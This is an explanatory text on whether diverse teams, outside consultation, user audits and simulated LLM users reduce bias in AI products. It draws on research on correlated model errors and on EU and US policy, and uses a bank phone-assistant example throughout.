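Women made up half of new hires into US jobs outside AI in 2025. If "AI professionals" and "AI roles" cover roughly the same work, women's low share of new AI hires suggests that their share of the US AI workforce is more likely to fall than rise.

If 27 per cent of the candidates are women, a randomly chosen team of eight has an 8 per cent chance of including no women. For eight executives chosen at random from a pool that is 13 per cent women, the chance is 33 per cent. The executives may matter more, because in the patent research, having women on a team changed what it worked on only when women led it.

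Recent figures on ethnicity are harder to find. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) cites a 2018 survey of 169 North American universities that award doctorates in computing. Black students made up 2.0 per cent of those enrolled and Latino students 1.7 per cent. Although 62.6 per cent of the students came from other countries, even among the rest the shares were only about 5.3 and 4.5 per cent.

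Students and staff from abroad bring variety that American ethnic categories do not capture, but the United States is attracting fewer of them. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

None of these figures shows how many developers have picked fruit for a living or used a relay service.

### Participatory design, advisers and user audits

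A team can ask outsiders for viewpoints it lacks. The main approaches differ in what they can reveal, when they happen and who makes the final decision.

| Approach | What it might reveal about the loan assistant | When | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Callers would rather learn how to qualify than hear that they do not | From the choice of problem onwards | The bank and the participants, if the bank agrees to share the decision |
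| Paid advisers and testers | The line closes in the middle of a word | During design and testing | The bank |
| Audits by users | Farm workers score badly after the credit union adopts the assistant | Mostly after release | The bank, sometimes under pressure from the press or a regulator |

In participatory design, the people a system will affect help make the design decisions, rather than only commenting on a finished plan. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in how computers would change their members' work.

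For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of their own views about who should receive a donation. An algorithm then used the models' outputs as votes on where each delivery should go. The participants decided how much each group's votes should count, giving nearly half the weight to staff and about a quarter to the recipient organisations.

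Lee and colleagues found that this voting method improved how the algorithm distributed food. It also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. A team that only compared the algorithm with those decisions might have treated the inconsistencies as correct. The method suits decisions that recur in the same form. It would be less useful for discovering new problems, because people can't vote on something nobody has mentioned, such as a phone line that closes too soon.

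Paid advisers can look for such problems directly, but a company's choice of advisers can limit the views it hears. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model for risks. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company acknowledged that its selection favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. A company that finds advisers through its own contacts may therefore pay for views it already has. The same could happen at the bank if the product manager asked branch staff to suggest friendly customers.

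Users can find faults that neither developers nor advisers thought to look for. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to examine a popular model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each person rated a small number of comments, and software estimated how that person would rate the rest. The software then identified topics where the person's ratings would probably differ from the model's.

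The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. For example, the model was too lenient towards veiled hate and too strict about slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves. Without the software, each participant would have had to rate thousands of comments to see these patterns.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Alicia DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for harmful behaviour in algorithms. They report that participants' own experiences of social bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted the results. Discussing the results with other users also helped participants make sense of them.

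This supports the belief that background affects which biases people notice, but it also means a group of auditors can share blind spots. An open invitation attracts people who have time, an internet connection and a complaint. Someone who hung up on the loan assistant and borrowed elsewhere will probably never see the invitation.

User audits also come late. By the time callers compare their experiences, the assistant has already turned some of them away. Early consultation can prevent that harm, but audits are still needed because they can reveal problems that arise only when the setting changes.

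### When consultation changes nothing

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation on the fourth rung and called it a form of tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear.

The same criticism applies to AI. Suppose the bank pays six people who stammer to try the assistant nine days before launch. All six ask for a longer pause, but the manager keeps the four-second limit and announces that the bank has consulted people with speech impairments. The testers identified the bias, but consulting them only made the product look fairer than it is.

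A company can have good reasons to reject advice. Advisers may disagree, and they aren't responsible for the product's cost, security or legality. A small group may also press its own interests at the expense of people who were not invited. These are reasons to explain a refusal, but they don't justify asking for advice that nobody intends to use.

The bank could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which findings would delay the launch. For example, it could promise to postpone the release if the assistant cuts off more than one tester in 20. The testers would still not control the product, but the manager could not quietly disregard their results.

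Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, warn against expecting diverse team members to stand in for the people a system affects. They recommend safe, anonymous ways for employees and outsiders to report concerns.

Their advice to consult people outside the team is more useful than their guideline that data science teams should be "as diverse as the populations" their systems will affect. No team of eight can be that diverse, but a team of any size can consult outsiders.

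### Asking an AI model to play the user

Consultation takes time and money, so some companies now sell simulated users. A developer might tell a language model to answer questions about a product as if it were a blind 60-year-old woman. If this worked, a team of eight could learn every group's views in an afternoon.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested the idea with 3,200 people in the United States and four language models. They covered 16 identities, such as Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each, they compared the models' answers with those of people in the group and those of outsiders imitating it.

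When asked what life is like for the group, the models often gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of the four models) for people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One model, asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, began by bringing up the impairment: "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances".

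Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Writers seldom state their identity, so a passage that mentions blind people may well come from a sighted author. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real group members but still differed from them.

The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members of the groups did. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

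For a team looking for bias, flattening a group's views into one typical answer may be the more serious fault, because developers have often already heard that answer. The bank, for example, needs to hear from the customer who says his silences come in the middle of a word.

These results cover only four models from 2023, and the researchers found no such misportrayal when they asked the models to judge whether a comment was toxic or to rephrase a text positively. They expect newer models to have the same faults as long as developers train them on similar text in a similar way.

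### Several models, similar mistakes

Consulting models from several companies may add less variety than a team hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

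Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A team that switches to more accurate models may therefore get fewer errors but less varied ones.

This matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If the bank used one model to design the assistant and another to review it, the reviewer could approve a mistake both had made.

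*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts gives an error variance of v(1 + 2r)/3, where v is the variance of one forecast's errors and r is the correlation between the forecasts' errors. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore reduces the variance by 15 per cent, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53 per cent. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the true gap may be smaller.

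These studies used test questions and forecasts, which have right answers, and none asked the models to find users whom a design leaves out. It is reasonable to infer that models that choose the same wrong option will also overlook the same callers, but the studies don't show this directly.

### Results in favour of AI reviewers

Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, the tool that supports methods like GenderMag, uses AI to look for design faults that exclude people. In its evaluation, human evaluators agreed with 97 of the 101 faults it reported, including some they had missed on their own. The tool missed 18 others, so it found about 84 per cent of the known faults.

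These figures may slightly overstate the tool's performance, because some evaluators read its explanation before judging its reports, and a plausible explanation can sway a judgment. Several of the problems it missed involved what users expect across a sequence of screens. For example, people using GenderMag by hand noticed that a "Start here" link did not lead to the first week of a course, where a user like Abi would expect it to go.

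*MatrAIx* (2026) describes a system with about 8.3 billion simulated people who can answer surveys, talk to chatbots and use websites and apps. In a controlled test, the simulated users followed their assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials (91.5 per cent), but this does not establish that real people would behave the same way. The paper recommends simulated users for screening a product before release and calls for human studies before any consequential decision.

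Other recent work suggests why people are still necessary. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found that models come close to people's average survey answers but fail to reproduce which groups answer alike and which differ. A team looking for bias needs to know those differences. *FocusGen* (2026), which simulates a focus group for visual design, did not test whether its simulated members share the preferences of the groups they represent.

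Researchers are trying to make simulated people less uniform. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses instructions that give each simulated person some views that are unusual for their group, such as a more liberal view of bank regulation than others with the same politics have. But *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) still lists capturing variety within groups and avoiding stereotypes as open problems.

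The safest use is probably to ask a model for possibilities and have people check them. Even an older model can help, as GPT-4 did when it mentioned hospital staff with a hearing impairment. The team does not need to assign the model an identity. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with invented personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, produced as wide a range of ideas as prompts with race or gender.

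The bank could ask a model to list callers who might be unable to finish the six questions. A good list would include people who stammer and people who use a relay operator. But text responses contain no spoken pauses, so a text model could simulate a caller who stammers for hours without ever reaching the four-second limit. Somebody would still have to call the number to test that limit.

### What laws and standards ask for

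Under Article 95 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office and the member states are to help organisations draw up voluntary codes of conduct. The codes may cover inclusive and diverse design, "including through the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of stakeholders. They should have clear objectives and indicators that measure progress.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act keeps the passage on development teams. No company has to adopt a code, and the Act's list of breaches that can lead to a fine does not include Article 95. Outsiders have a firmer right under Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority that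 supervises the market.

A code's indicators could also measure the wrong thing, such as the number of women on a team, which is easy to count. A better measure would be how many biases the team reported before release and how many it fixed.

The US framework for managing AI risk is also voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that a team with diverse members (for example, in demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds) should inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. It also recommends feedback from people outside the team, and regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

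NIST reasons that a diverse team "contributes to more open sharing of ideas and assumptions", which creates opportunities to surface problems. The two large reviews of team discussions do not support this, so a manager cannot count on a diverse team to share ideas openly. The advice to seek outside feedback does not depend on diverse teams being more open.

The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion threatens the section on workforce diversity in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), although the framework still contained the original text in August 2026. The instruction need not affect the passages on outside feedback and independent assessment.

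Other federal policies discourage diversity programmes. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end their own and required federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run none that violate anti-discrimination law. A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but set no rule about who may build them.

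### Reasons for and against a policy on team composition

Supporters argue that the people who study and build AI systems have too little in common with the people at risk from them. Kuhlman and colleagues found that 44 of 57 fairness experiments presented at two leading conferences in 2019 concerned race or gender, while women and Black and Latino people were scarce in computing. They also cite a survey in which practitioners blamed some of their blind spots on a lack of varied perspectives in their teams. Supporters consider official guidance useful because, without it, a company in a hurry will keep recruiting from the same places.

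Supporters of diverse teams also argue that excluding people from AI jobs, which pay well and carry influence, is unfair even if the products turn out the same. Sarah Steinberg of LinkedIn told Carrier Management that women could lose economic mobility and decision-making power.

Critics, including the Trump administration, argue that diversity programmes can treat applicants as members of groups rather than judging them on individual merit. They regard a preference based on race or sex as discrimination, whatever its purpose, and US law has long restricted such preferences in hiring. Some also worry that developers who aim for diversity will distort a model's output. The July 2025 executive order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images.

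Part of this dispute is about values, which evidence about bias cannot settle. A policy on representation may be fair or unfair to applicants, whatever its effect on software. The claim that more diverse teams build less biased software is easier to assess. Kuhlman and colleagues say that greater diversity among designers would have been integral to avoiding the errors reported in *Gender Shades* and similar cases, but they do not compare the teams behind those products with more diverse ones.

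The two sides could agree on some measures. A bank that pays people who stammer to test its phone line learns something its own engineers could not tell it, without choosing employees by race or sex. BSA, a software industry group, similarly recommended in its comments on the first draft of the NIST framework that companies consult outside stakeholders where the internal team lacks diversity.
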